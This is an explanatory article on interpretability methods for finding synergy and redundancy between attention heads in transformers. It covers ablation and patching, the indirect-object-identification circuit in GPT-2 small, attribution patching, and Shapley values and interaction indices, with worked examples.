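# Shapley interaction values for detecting synergy between attention heads in transformers

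## Attention heads, ablation, and what a joint effect is

Shapley interaction values measure how much two members of a group achieve together beyond what they achieve separately. They come from cooperative game theory, which studies how to divide a team's winnings among its members. Researchers have begun to apply them, or close relatives of them, to attention heads, the parallel units that make up each attention layer of a transformer, the network design behind current language models. The usual way to learn what a head does is to switch it off and measure how much worse the model does at some task. This works badly when two heads are useful only together (synergy) or when each covers for the other (redundancy), because the heads' individual scores are then misleading about the pair. Some researchers think scoring heads one at a time is good enough, some think pairs need their own scores,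 and others think even a score per pair leaves out too much.

### The residual stream and its heads

A transformer reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps a long list of numbers for each token position. This running list is the residual stream. It starts as the sum of two codes, one for the token and one for its position, and every layer reads it and adds something to it. If x is the stream when it reaches a layer with heads h₁ to h₁₂, the attention part of that layer changes it to

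x + h₁(x) + h₂(x) + … + h₁₂(x).

Each head gives weights to the current and earlier positions, gathers information from the positions with high weights, and writes the result into the stream at the current position. Multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), the second kind of unit, work on each position separately and also add their output to the stream. At the end, a rescaling step and a final matrix turn the stream into logits, one raw score for every token in the vocabulary. The higher a token's logit, the more probable the model makes it as the next token. GPT-2 small, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, has 12 layers of 12 heads, or 144 in all. Researchers label each head by its layer and its number within that layer, both counted from zero, so 9.6 is head 6 of layer 9.

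The outputs of heads add up in the stream, but their effects on the answer need not, because later parts of the model read what earlier heads wrote. The steps that turn the stream into attention weights, MLP outputs and rescaled values are not linear. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidvanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) proves that a head does not interact with the rest of the model if everything downstream of it is linear up to a constant.

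### A task with a known circuit

Most of what researchers know about joint effects between heads comes from one small task, indirect object identification (IOI). In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) tested GPT-2 small on unfinished sentences such as "After John and Mary went to the shop, John gave a drink to". The next word should be "Mary", the indirect object, rather than "John", the subject, which appears twice. They scored the model by the logit difference, the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". Over 100,000 sentences the difference averaged 3.56, or odds of about 35 to 1 for the correct name, and the correct name had the higher logit 99.3% of the time.

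A model can solve the task by listing the names, removing the one that occurs twice, and outputting the one that remains. Wang and colleagues traced this procedure to 26 of the 144 heads, which they sorted into seven roles.

| Role | Heads | What they do |
|---|---|---|
| Previous-token | 2.2, 4.11 | Copy information about the first "John" to the token after it |
| Duplicate-token | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | At the second "John", attend to the first and signal the repetition |
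| Induction | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | Send a similar signal by way of the previous-token heads |
| S-inhibition | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | Carry the signal to the end of the sentence and steer the name movers away from "John" |
| Name mover | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | Attend to "Mary" and copy it to the output |
| Negative name mover | 10.7, 11.10 | Attend to names as name movers do, but lower the logit of the name |
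| Backup name mover | 9.0, 9.7, 10.1, 10.2, 10.6, 10.10, 11.2, 11.9 | Add little in the intact model, and take over when the name movers are missing |

The evidence for these roles goes beyond attention patterns. For instance, to test whether the name movers copy names, Wang and colleagues passed the stream at a name's position through each head's output matrices and checked whether that name was among the top five predictions. It was more than 95% of the time for all three name movers, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

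The table shows two ways heads can depend on each other. First, the roles form a chain. Name movers need the output of the S-inhibition heads to attend to the right name, and the S-inhibition heads need the output of the duplicate-token and induction heads to identify which name occurs twice. Second, within a role, several heads do much the same job in parallel.

### Three ways to remove a head

Ablating a head means replacing its output with something that carries no information about the task, while the rest of the model runs as usual. The simplest replacement is zero. Kadem and Zheng (2026), in *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention*, trace the practice to a 2019 study by Michel and colleagues, who tested the 144 heads of the language model BERT and found that most contributed little. But zero is arbitrary. Later parts of the model may rely on a head's average output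 as a constant, and Wang and colleagues found the results of zero ablation noisy.

Wang and colleagues used mean ablation instead, which replaces the head's output with its average over a set of reference sentences. The average keeps what those sentences share and removes what varies between them, so the choice of sentences determines what the ablation removes. Averaging over IOI sentences would remove information about which name is repeated but keep the information that a name is repeated, because every IOI sentence repeats one. They therefore averaged over sentences with the same grammar but three unrelated names, none of them repeated. They also averaged each template separately, so that each position had the same grammatical role in every sentence being averaged.

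The remaining option is to replace the head's output with its output on another, counterfactual prompt. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) reports the argument that zeros and averages both push the model too far from states it could actually reach. In *How to use and interpret activation patching*, Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) add that the choice of prompt controls which information changes. For example, if a model completes "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome", values from "The Louvre is in" change the landmark but not the language or the kind of question, so they pick out the parts of the model that deal with the landmark. Values from an Italian version of the sentence would pick out the parts that respond to the language.

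### Noising and denoising

An experimenter can copy values in either direction between a run on a clean prompt and a run on a corrupted one. *Noising* starts from the clean run, overwrites one head with its value from the corrupted run, and records how far the score falls. This tests whether the head is necessary. *Denoising* starts from the corrupted run, restores one head's clean value, and records how far the score rises. This tests whether the head is sufficient. Vaidvanathan and colleagues take their terms from causal mediation analysis, a branch of statistics in which the noising effect is called the natural indirect effect (NIE) and the denoising effect is called the pure indirect effect (PIE). The two effects often differ, and the difference equals the interaction between the head and the rest of the model.

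Denoising heads one at a time recovers only part of the IOI circuit. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, tried this with two methods of corrupting the prompt, and counted a head as found if its effect lay two standard deviations from the average over all heads. Using logit difference as the metric, they found three of the four S-inhibition heads with both methods, but only one of the three name movers, the heads that write the answer. Every head they found belonged to the circuit.

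### How the backup heads came to light

The backup name movers do not show up in a search of the intact model. Several heads seemed to perform each role, so Wang and colleagues knocked out all three known name movers at once to check whether they had missed any. To their surprise, the logit difference fell by only 5%. With the three heads still knocked out, they repeated the path patching that had first led them to the name movers. Path patching changes a head's output only along chosen routes, in this case the direct route to the logits. Heads that had contributed slightly before were now the main contributors. Wang and colleagues kept the eight that had no other role and whose effect exceeded 2%, a cut-off they admit is arbitrary.

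These eight heads behave differently from one another. Four of them (9.0, 10.1, 10.6 and 10.10) attend and copy much as the name movers do. Two write both names about equally, 11.2 favours "John", and 9.7 attends to the second "John" and writes against it. The negative name movers also opposed the right answer less after the knockout, and 10.7 began to support it. The drop was only 5% because the backups added support and the negative heads' opposition weakened. *Copy Suppression* (2023) later confirmed that these two groups compensate by different mechanisms.

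The size of the drop depends on the set-up. In *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026), removing the three name movers lowers the logit difference from 2.57 by 0.28, about 11%. Removing the three name movers and the eight backups together lowers it by 1.30, almost twice the sum of the eleven single-head effects, 0.67.

Wang and colleagues guessed that the backups came from dropout, a training technique that disables random parts of a network so that it learns not to depend on any one of them. Dropout cannot be the whole explanation, because McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, ablated attention layers in models trained without dropout and still saw other layers compensate. Compensation also occurs outside IOI sentences. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) measured the heads of another model, Pythia-1B, on a million tokens of general text and found partial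 compensation for many heads in the later layers.

In *Attributing to interactions with GCPD and GWPD*, MacLeod, Nitishinskaya and Shlegeris use the backup heads to argue that a researcher who does not measure interactions is assuming they are zero. They also suggest a check that takes little compute, which is to ablate a set of heads together and compare the damage with the summed damage from ablating each head alone. A mismatch proves that some of the heads interact but does not identify which ones, and there may be a match only because several interactions cancel.

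### The value function

Measuring which heads interact, and how strongly, requires a score for every combination of them. Given a set N of heads to study, a task and an ablation method, the value function v(S) is the model's score on the task when the heads in a subset S of N are intact and the other heads in N are ablated. So v(N) is the score of the whole model, and v(∅) is the score with every head in N ablated, which need not be zero.

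Wang and colleagues measured their circuit with a function of this kind, the average logit difference when everything outside the circuit is knocked out. The circuit scored 0.46 below the full model's 3.56, so it kept 87% of the performance. *The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions* (2026) computes a complete value function for ten of the heads. Each head can be intact or mean-ablated, which gives 2¹⁰ = 1,024 subsets, all scored on 30 prompts, with five separate draws of prompts. The paper defines v as the *negative* of the logit difference, so readers have to flip the signs of its results before comparing them with results that use the logit difference itself.

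Noising and denoising use only a few of these values:

- noising effect of head i = v(N) − v(N without i)
- denoising effect of head i = v({i}) − v(∅)

When heads feed one another, v({i}) − v(∅) can differ from the denoising effect measured by a patching experiment. Patching pastes in the output that the head produced on the clean prompt, when all earlier heads were working, and lets later heads respond. In v({i}), the head computes its output from a residual stream already altered by the ablation of earlier heads, and the later heads stay ablated. Heimersheim and Nanda give a toy circuit in which pasting in one late neuron's clean value restores the right answer, even though the attention head that feeds the neuron is still corrupted. In the worked examples below, the denoising effect always means v({i}) − v(∅).

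### The mixed difference

Take two heads i and j, and let S now be the context, the set of other heads that stay intact while the experimenter tests the pair. The mixed difference is

v(S with i and j) − v(S with i) − v(S with j) + v(S).

The mixed difference for heads i and j is the gain from adding both to the context, minus the gains from adding each alone. Equivalently, it is the amount by which the presence of either head changes the contribution of the other. A positive mixed difference is synergy, since the pair adds more than the sum of its members, and a negative one is redundancy. *IMPACT-VLA* (2026), a study of input blocks in models that act on images and instructions, interprets the signs the same way but cautions that a negative value can also mean that one part suppresses the other.

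Other authors use these terms and signs differently, which makes results easy to misread. Many experiments start from the intact model and measure the damage from ablating heads. If D(i), D(j) and D(i, j) are the damage from ablating i, j and both, the mixed difference in the context of all the other heads is D(i) + D(j) − D(i, j). When two heads can compensate for each other's loss, ablating both does more damage than the sum of the single ablations, so their mixed difference is negative. *Gotta Catch them all* (2026), which studies the heads behind sycophancy, a model's habit of agreeing with its user, calls such pairs "synergistic". The cross-interaction of Vaidvanathan and colleagues also has the opposite sign to the mixed difference.

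The mixed difference also depends on the choice of score. Suppose a model has to choose between two names, and two heads each add 2 to a logit difference that starts at 0. Their effects add exactly, so the mixed difference in logits is 0. If the score is instead the probability of the right name, it is 0.50 with neither head, 0.88 with one and 0.98 with both, so the mixed difference is 0.98 − 0.88 − 0.88 + 0.50 = −0.28. This redundancy comes entirely from the curve that turns logits into probabilities. Heimersheim and Nanda prefer the logit difference for a related reason, which is that adding 2 to a logit can raise a probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on where it starts.

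### Two pairs, worked through

Two idealised pairs of heads are the extreme cases. In the AND pair, the model succeeds only if both heads are intact. In the OR pair, it succeeds if at least one head is intact. Success counts as 1, failure as 0, and the context is empty.

| | v(∅) | v({i}) | v({j}) | v({i, j}) | Noising, each head | Denoising, each head | Mixed difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
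| AND pair | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | +1 |
| OR pair | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | −1 |

In the AND pair, removing either head takes the score from 1 to 0, so noising gives each head a credit of 1, for a total of 2, although the pair together adds only 1. Denoising gives each head no credit, because restoring one while the other is ablated leaves the score at 0. In the OR pair, noising gives neither head any credit and denoising gives both full credit, because either head is enough on its own. Heimersheim and Nanda, who use the same two cases, expect AND structures where a later head depends on an earlier one and OR structures where a model has backup heads.

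With only two heads, the mixed difference equals the noising effect of either head minus its denoising effect. This gives 1 − 0 = +1 for the AND pair and 0 − 1 = −1 for the OR pair. An experimenter who patches in both directions can therefore compute the interaction from these two effects, but this no longer holds when there is a third head.

### Three heads: the running example

Suppose heads A and B can each copy a name to the output, and head C supplies the signal that determines which name they copy. The model succeeds when C is intact and at least one of A and B is intact. In the IOI circuit, A would be a name mover, B a backup name mover, and C an S-inhibition head. Real heads have partial effects, while the effects in this example are all-or-nothing.

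| Intact heads | v |
|---|---|
| none | 0 |
| A | 0 |
| B | 0 |
| C | 0 |
| A, B | 0 |
| A, C | 1 |
| B, C | 1 |
| A, B, C | 1 |

Noising gives A a score of 1 − 1 = 0, because B and C still succeed without it, and B scores 0 for the same reason. C scores 1 − 0 = 1. Denoising gives all three heads 0, since no head succeeds alone. A researcher who kept only the heads with nonzero noising scores would keep only C, which fails by itself.

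Head A interacts with both B and C, but both of its effects are 0, and so is the gap between them, which makes A look as if it neither matters nor interacts with anything. With B ablated, the mixed difference of A and C is 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = +1, a pure synergy. With C intact, the mixed difference of A and B is 1 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −1, a pure redundancy. The +1 and the −1 cancel in the gap for A because it treats B and C together as "the rest of the model".

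Each pair's mixed difference also depends on the context. A and B are redundant when C is intact, but when C is ablated neither has any effect, so their mixed difference is 0. A and C are synergistic when B is ablated, but when B is intact their mixed difference is 1 − 0 − 1 + 0 = 0, because B already does what A would have added. Giving a pair a single score therefore requires choosing how much weight each context gets. The Shapley interaction index takes a weighted average over all of them.

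## The case for scoring heads and edges one at a time

Averaging a pair's mixed difference over every context quickly becomes impossible, since the 144 heads of GPT-2 small have about 2 × 10⁴³ subsets. Many researchers therefore use additive attribution, which gives each head or connection a single score and treats the effect of a set as the sum of its members' scores. They know that transformers are not linear, but they argue that additive scores require little enough computation to rank every part of a model, and that the top-ranked parts have repeatedly turned out to contain the circuit.

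### What exact patching costs

Computing time matters most for edges, the connections from each component to every later one that reads its output. Edges are more informative than heads because they show which head feeds which. Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, count 32,491 edges in GPT-2 small.

A transformer with 12 layers of 12 heads has 32,491 edges. Each head reads the residual stream separately for its queries and keys, which set the attention weights, and for its values, which hold the information it copies. The 12 heads in a layer therefore have 36 inputs. Each input receives the initial token and position embedding, plus the outputs of the 12 heads and one MLP in every earlier layer. Over 12 layers, this gives 31,320 edges into heads. The MLPs, which also read the heads of their own layer, receive 1,014 edges, and the final logits receive 157.

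Patching one edge exactly takes one forward pass, in which the experimenter noises only the sender's contribution to one receiver. Patching every edge takes 32,491 passes per pair of prompts, or more than 32 million for 1,000 pairs. Scoring every head exactly takes only 144 passes per pair, so for a small model the main reason to approximate is the number of edges.

### Attribution patching, step by step

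In 2023 Neel Nanda proposed a shortcut, attribution patching, which estimates all these effects at once from the slope of the score. Syed, Rager and Conmy (2024), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, applied it to every edge and turned it into a method for finding circuits, edge attribution patching (EAP). It works as follows:

1. Run the model on the corrupted prompt and store the output of every component.
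2. Run it on the clean prompt and store the same outputs.
3. Run one backward pass from the clean prompt's score. This is the procedure that training uses to compute gradients, and here it gives the slope of the score with respect to each component's input.
4. For each edge, subtract the sender's clean output from its corrupted output, multiply the difference by the gradient at the receiver's input, and add up the products.
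5. Average over the prompt pairs, sort the edges by absolute score, keep the top k and prune the rest.

In symbols, the score of the edge from sender u to receiver v is

(corrupted output of u − clean output of u) · (gradient of the score at the input of v).

This is the first-order term of a Taylor expansion, a linear estimate of how much the score would change if the experimenter corrupted the edge. One backward pass is enough for every edge because a receiver's input is the sum of the outputs sent to it. A small change affects that sum in the same way whichever sender it comes from, so all edges into the same input share one gradient.

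Take the edge from the S-inhibition head 8.6 to the query input of the name mover 9.9, with invented numbers and two dimensions instead of the real 768. Suppose head 8.6 outputs (2.0, 1.0) on the clean prompt and (0.5, 1.5) on the corrupted one, a difference of (−1.5, 0.5). If the gradient of the logit difference at the query input is (0.4, −0.2), the score is

(−1.5 × 0.4) + (0.5 × −0.2) = −0.7.

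EAP predicts that corrupting this edge would lower the logit difference from 3.5 to 2.8. A second edge into the same input, from a head whose output changes by only (0.1, 0.1), scores 0.04 − 0.02 = 0.02, which makes it an early candidate for pruning. The predicted effect of corrupting both edges is the sum of their scores, −0.7 + 0.02 = −0.68, because a linear estimate has no term for a joint effect.

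Scoring the edges also gives the head scores without extra model runs, because by the chain rule the scores of all the edges that leave a head add up to the head's own attribution-patching score.

A backward pass takes roughly twice as much computation as a forward pass, so EAP takes about as much as four forward passes per prompt pair. Patching each edge of GPT-2 small takes about 8,000 times as much computation as EAP, and this ratio grows with the number of edges.

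### Recovering circuits that people had found by hand

Syed and colleagues compared EAP with ACDC, the algorithm that *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* introduced. ACDC patches the edges in the graph of connections one at a time and removes an edge if the score hardly changes. Removed edges stay removed, so ACDC tests later edges in a partly ablated model, whereas EAP scores every edge in the intact model.

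The comparison used three tasks with previously published circuits: IOI; Greater-Than, in which GPT-2 small completes a sentence such as "The war lasted from the year 1741 to the year 17" with a later year; and Docstring, in which a small attention-only model completes the documentation of a Python function. At every cut-off, Syed and colleagues compared the share of the published circuit that a method recovered with the share of other edges it wrongly included. EAP had the largest area under the resulting curve on IOI and Greater-Than. On Docstring, ACDC did better than EAP when it scored edges by KL divergence, a measure of how far the whole output distribution has moved. Running EAP first and then ACDC on the remaining edges worked better on Docstring than EAP alone, and Syed and colleagues recommend this order.

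The individual IOI scores also make sense. Edges outside the published circuit have scores close to zero, with a standard deviation of 0.008 compared with 0.14 for edges inside it. Only six outside edges score beyond ±0.25. Edges from name movers tend to have negative scores, because corrupting them lowers the logit difference, and edges from negative name movers have positive ones. At the cut-off that Syed and colleagues chose for display, the IOI network contains all three name movers, both negative name movers and six of the eight backup name movers, along with heads from outside the circuit such as 9.8 and 10.3. The backups probably pass the cut-off because they contribute slightly even in the intact model, but their scores do not indicate that they are backups.

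Agreement with published circuits is weaker evidence than it looks. Syed and colleagues acknowledge that circuits found by people are imperfect. And Wang and colleagues found most of the IOI circuit by patching one head at a time, which favors one-at-a-time estimates when they are judged against that circuit.

The scores are also poor estimates of the effect of patching each edge. On Docstring, where the model was small enough to patch every edge exactly, EAP scores explained only 27% of the variance in the exact effects and were on average about twice as large as they should have been. The largest errors came from edges that start at the token and position codes. EAP therefore succeeds on these tasks because it ranks the important edges near the top, even though it measures their effects inaccurately.

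### Averaging the gradient along a path

EAP makes some errors because it measures the slope at a single point. If the score is flat there, EAP assigns an edge almost no importance, however much the score would change further along. EAP also cannot use KL divergence from the clean output, because the divergence is at its minimum on the clean run, where every gradient is zero.

Hanna and colleagues fixed this with integrated gradients, an older technique for scoring a network's inputs. Their method, EAP-IG, blends the token embeddings of the corrupted and clean prompts in several proportions, computes the gradient at each blend and uses the average in place of EAP's single gradient. They used five blends, so EAP-IG is in theory five times slower than EAP.

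Suppose an edge carries a single number x, which moves evenly from 0 on the corrupted prompt to 4 on the clean one. The score rises one-for-one with x until x reaches 2, then stays flat, so corrupting the edge lowers the score by 2. EAP uses only the slope at the clean value, which is 0, and so estimates the effect as 0. EAP-IG averages the slopes at 0.8, 1.6, 2.4, 3.2 and 4.0, which are 1, 1, 0, 0 and 0, and multiplies the average, 0.4, by the change of −4. The result, −1.6, differs from the true effect of −2, but it clearly separates the edge from unimportant ones.

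To judge the two methods, Hanna and colleagues looked at faithfulness rather than overlap with a known circuit. They kept the circuit's edges clean, corrupted all the others and measured how much of the gap between corrupted and clean performance the circuit recovered. A score of 1 means that the circuit does as well as the whole model. They hoped to recover at least 85% with 1–2% of the edges, and tested GPT-2 small on six tasks:

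| Task | What the model completes | Result |
|---|---|---|
| IOI | The name of the indirect object | EAP and EAP-IG both level off at about 0.6; exact patching soon passes 0.8 |
| Gender bias | A pronoun after a profession | Both fall short of exact patching in circuits of up to 500 edges, but exceed 0.8 |
| Greater-Than | A later year | EAP-IG leads EAP by about 0.1 in small circuits |
| Capital–country | The country of a capital city | EAP-IG leads by at least 0.2 at every size |
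| Subject–verb agreement | A verb that fits the subject | EAP's circuits fail completely until they reach 1,000 edges |
| Hypernymy | The category of a thing, such as "gems" for diamonds | At 2,000 edges, EAP-IG with KL divergence is fully faithful and EAP is halfway there |

The failure on subject–verb agreement shows how a single bad score can ruin a circuit. EAP scored the edge from the token embeddings to the first MLP too low, and little else works without that edge. Many of the heads it selected therefore had no inputs in the circuit, and at 100 and 200 edges the clean-up step deleted the whole circuit.

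EAP-IG's circuits matched or beat EAP's on every task when both methods used the task's own score. Its scores also correlated with exact patching at above 0.8 on every task, always more closely than EAP's. But it did not consistently estimate the size of the effects better, and its ranking of the full list of edges was further from exact patching's ranking than EAP's was. Its advantage was in the first 50 or so edges. EAP-IG fell short on IOI with the logit difference, though not with KL divergence. This shortfall is a concern because IOI is the task with the best-documented backup heads.

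### How EAP and its variants score on recent benchmarks

These early comparisons used small models and a handful of tasks. The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (*MIB*; Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) extended them to models of up to 8 billion parameters and added arithmetic, multiple-choice questions and school science questions to IOI. Each method ranks the edges, and the benchmark measures the faithfulness of circuits at ten sizes, from 0.1% of the edges to all of them. The circuit performance ratio (CPR) is the area under the faithfulness curve. It is higher for circuits that do the task well, including those that do it better than the full model. The circuit–model distance (CMD) is the area between the curve and 1. It is lower for circuits that behave more like the full model, and 0 is perfect.

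EAP-IG had the best average on both measures. Exact edge patching took too long on the two larger models, but the results on the smaller ones are surprising. The distances below are CMD scores, so lower is better:

| Method | IOI, GPT-2 small | IOI, Qwen-2.5 0.5B | Multiple choice, Qwen-2.5 0.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random ranking | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Exact edge patching | 0.02 | 0.49 | 0.36 |
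| EAP | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.07 |
| EAP-IG | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.08 |
| Learned mask (UGS) | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.20 |

On Qwen-2.5, both approximations did far better than the exact effects they approximate. Mueller and colleagues offer two explanations. Exact patching is so slow that they ran it on fewer examples, and even an exact single-edge effect may poorly predict what happens when many edges are removed at once. EAP-IG may suffer less from the second problem because it measures each edge's slope at several blended prompts, each of which slightly changes the state of the whole model.

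If joint effects were the main obstacle, methods that ablate many edges together should perform best. One such method, uniform gradient sampling (UGS), trains a mask over all the edges at once, but it came first on neither measure. Plain EAP also did well. On Llama-3.1 8B, its CMD was 0.01 for IOI and 0.18 for the harder science questions, where EAP-IG scored 0.22. In 2025, a defender of additive scores could fairly point out that accounting for joint effects had brought little benefit.

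That argument weakened when Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026) trained scores for all components together in *Matryoshka attribution*. At each training step, their method draws a random circuit size k, keeps roughly the k highest-scoring components, and pushes the rest towards their values on the counterfactual prompt. It then adjusts the scores so that the model keeps its original answer. In September 2026 the method led the benchmark's official leaderboard with an average CPR of 5.6, against 1.95 for the second entry.

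The lead is probably smaller than it looks from these numbers. Arora and colleagues themselves criticise CPR, because a circuit can score far above 1 on faithfulness and because large circuits dominate the average. They propose another measure, compactness, which rewards small circuits that still give the right answer. Integrated gradients sometimes beat their standard method on that measure. The weaker gradient methods' rankings differed from theirs mainly for MLP blocks and hardly at all for attention heads.

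Arora and colleagues' method is also additive in one important respect, because it gives each component a single score and selects a circuit from the top of the list. But it learns each score from runs in which many other components are ablated. Its success therefore supports giving each head one score, but not measuring that score with every other head intact. The two approaches are still mathematically close, since Arora and colleagues prove that a single step of their training gives, in expectation, a form of integrated gradients.

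Other researchers have kept EAP's framework but changed parts of it. *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (2025) modifies the backward pass, and *When Attribution Patching Lies* (2026) adds a second-order correction. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) replaces integrated gradients with a different rule for computing gradients and reports good results for edges. *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task* (2025) explores combinations of several methods.

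### Predicting the effect of ablating random sets

A good ranking does not prove that effects add up. In *Decomposing and Editing Predictions by Modeling Model Computation*, Shah, Ilyas and Mądry (2024) tested additivity more directly by checking whether a sum of component scores can predict the model's output when a random set of components is ablated. Their method, COAR, ablates thousands of random sets, records the output each time and fits a linear regression whose coefficients are the component scores. They then ablated new random sets and correlated the predicted outputs with the real ones.

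The three main experiments used image classifiers:

| Model | Components | Share ablated in training | Ablation runs per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 2,306 convolutional filters | 10% | 50,000 |
| ResNet-50 | 22,720 convolutional filters | 5% | 100,000 |
| Vision transformer ViT-B/16 | 82,944 rows of weight matrices | 5% | 200,000 |

Shah and colleagues found high average correlations on all three models, although they acknowledge that the components interact in highly non-linear ways. COAR also predicted better than every baseline at every ablation fraction they tested. One baseline ablated components one at a time, and another estimated the effects of those ablations from gradients, much as attribution patching does. As in the 2026 benchmark, the best additive scores came from ablating components in sets.

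This is the most direct evidence that additive scores can predict joint ablations, but the components were filters and rows of weights, not attention heads, and the ablated fractions were small, which favours additivity. If each component has a 5% chance of ablation, both members of a given pair are ablated in only 1 run in 400, so a regression has few examples of their joint effect. In an OR pair of heads, the score drops by 1 only when both are ablated. At a 5% ablation rate, this pair adds about a nineteenth as much variance to the results as a single head whose ablation always lowers the score by 1, so a linear model can miss the pair entirely and still achieve a high correlation. At a 50% rate, the pair adds three-quarters as much variance as the single head, and missing it would lower the correlation much more. Tests of a circuit's faithfulness ablate a far larger fraction, since a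 circuit that keeps 1–2% of the edges leaves the other 98–99% ablated.

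## The case for Shapley interaction scores

Scoring pairs of heads as well as single heads is the direct way to capture the joint effects that additive scores miss. Cooperative game theory has several rules for weighting the contexts in which a pair's mixed difference can be measured. The best known is the Shapley interaction index, which extends the Shapley value, an older rule for scoring one player at a time.

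### The Shapley value of a single head

In 1953 Lloyd Shapley proposed a way to divide a team's winnings. Players join the team one at a time, each gets credit for the change in winnings when they join, and each player's credits are averaged over all possible orders. Applied to attention heads, the method starts with every head ablated and restores them one at a time.

The three heads in the running example can be restored in six orders. The model succeeds once C and at least one of A and B are intact, so in each order, the head that completes the first working pair gets all the credit.

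| Order of restoring | Head that gets the credit |
|---|---|
| A, B, C | C |
| A, C, B | C |
| B, A, C | C |
| B, C, A | C |
| C, A, B | A |
| C, B, A | B |

Head C gets the credit in four of the six orders, so its Shapley value is 2/3, while A and B each have 1/6. The Shapley value is the first score to give all three heads some credit, since noising gave none to A or B and denoising gave none to any of the three.

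For a group of n heads, the Shapley value of head i is a weighted sum over every context S that does not contain i:

φ(i) = Σ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! × [v(S with i) − v(S)].

The weight is the probability that the heads in S, and no others, come before i in a random order. Every context size gets the same total weight, 1/n. In GPT-2 small, which has 144 heads, the context with all other heads intact, which noising uses, gets 1/144 of the total weight, as does the context with all other heads ablated.

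The Shapley value is the only rule that satisfies four axioms:

- Efficiency: the heads' scores add up to the total effect, v(N) − v(∅).
- Symmetry: two heads that make the same difference in every context get the same score.
- Dummy: a head that never changes the model's score gets 0.
- Linearity: if the model's score is the sum of two other scores, each head's value is the sum of its values for those two.

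Efficiency prevents the double counting that noising produced for the AND pair. Linearity lets researchers compute values prompt by prompt and average them afterwards. *Neuron Shapley* (Ghorbani and Zou, 2020) gives the example of hospitals that cannot share their test data but can each compute values for a model and then add their results together.

The axioms justify how credit is divided, but they do not establish what the resulting number means. *Beyond Shapley Values* (2025) argues that Shapley values remain ambiguous as measures of importance, and that game theory has many other ways to divide a total.

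### Scoring neurons and heads

Ghorbani and Zou estimated Shapley values for the 17,216 filters of Inception-v3, an image classifier. They used accuracy as the value function and mean ablation to remove filters. Removing the ten filters with the highest values reduced accuracy from 74% to 38%, and removing the top twenty reduced it to 8%. Removing twenty random filters made no difference. This contrast shows that the method finds filters that matter, but it doesn't show how much averaging over subsets of filters improves on ablating filters one at a time.

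Fekete and Bjerva (2024), in *Linguistically Grounded Analysis of Language Models using Shapley Head Values*, applied the idea to attention heads. They studied BERT and RoBERTa, language models with 144 heads each, on 67 kinds of grammatical contrast, such as "Many girls insulted themselves" against "Many girls insulted herself". They trained each model to pick the grammatical sentence, used its accuracy as v, and estimated each head's Shapley value for every kind of contrast. When they grouped contrasts with similar head values, many grammatically related ones ended up together, such as those involving "ever" and other words that normally need a negation or a question nearby. Pruning the ten highest-valued heads, 7% of the total, had a large effect on accuracy for various contrasts.

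Both studies skip contexts in which much of the model is missing. Ghorbani and Zou count a filter's contribution as zero once accuracy falls below a threshold, because they consider the network dead at that point. Fekete and Bjerva stop sampling a head's contributions once fewer than half the heads remain. This saves computing time, but the Shapley formula gives half of its weight to contexts with fewer than half of the heads intact. If a head has many backups, its contribution may be visible only in those contexts.

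A small group of players doesn't need such a shortcut. *Circuit Fingerprints* (2026) divides one head's importance on the IOI task among its query, key and value inputs. These three players have only eight subsets, so the method can run the head with every mixture of clean and corrupted inputs. The three Shapley values add up to the head's total importance and serve as weights for the edges into it. *Who Does What in Deep Learning?* (2025) also uses Shapley values to score a network's units one by one.

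### AND and OR get the same Shapley values

A head's Shapley value includes its joint effects with other heads but does not separate them from its individual effect. In the AND pair, the head added second gets the credit, and in the OR pair, the head added first gets it. Each head is added first in half of the orders, so all four heads have a Shapley value of 1/2. Two heads that do not interact and each add 1/2 also have this value.

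| Pair | Shapley value of each head | Mixed difference |
|---|---|---|
| AND: both heads needed | 1/2 | +1 |
| OR: either head enough | 1/2 | −1 |
| Independent: each adds 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |

A researcher who sees only the Shapley values cannot tell how much of its score a pair would keep if one head were removed. An OR pair would keep its full score of 1, an independent pair would drop to 1/2, and an AND pair would drop to 0.

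Ghorbani and Zou offer another example in support of Shapley values, but it makes the problem clearer. In it, two neurons improve performance if both are present or both are absent, and harm it if only one is present. Suppose the score is 1 in the good cases and 0 in the bad ones. Adding the first neuron lowers the score by 1, and adding the second raises it by 1. Averaged over the two orders, each neuron's Shapley value is 0, the same as that of a neuron that does nothing. Their mixed difference, however, is 1 − 0 − 0 + 1 = +2.

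### The Shapley interaction index

Grabisch and Roubens (1999), in *An axiomatic approach to the concept of interaction among players*, gave axioms for scoring the interaction within any group of players. For a pair of heads, the Shapley interaction index (SII) is the weighted average of their mixed difference over every context S that contains neither of them:

SII(i, j) = Σ |S|! (n − |S| − 2)! / (n − 1)! × (mixed difference of i and j in context S).

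The weights again come from random orders. *The Shapley Taylor Interaction Index* (Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Agarwal, 2020) describes the process, which fuses i and j into one artificial player, puts this player and the remaining heads in a random order, and computes the mixed difference in the context of the heads that come before the fused pair. The (n − 1)! in the formula comes from ordering these n − 1 players. Each context size from 0 to n − 2 gets a total weight of 1/(n − 1).

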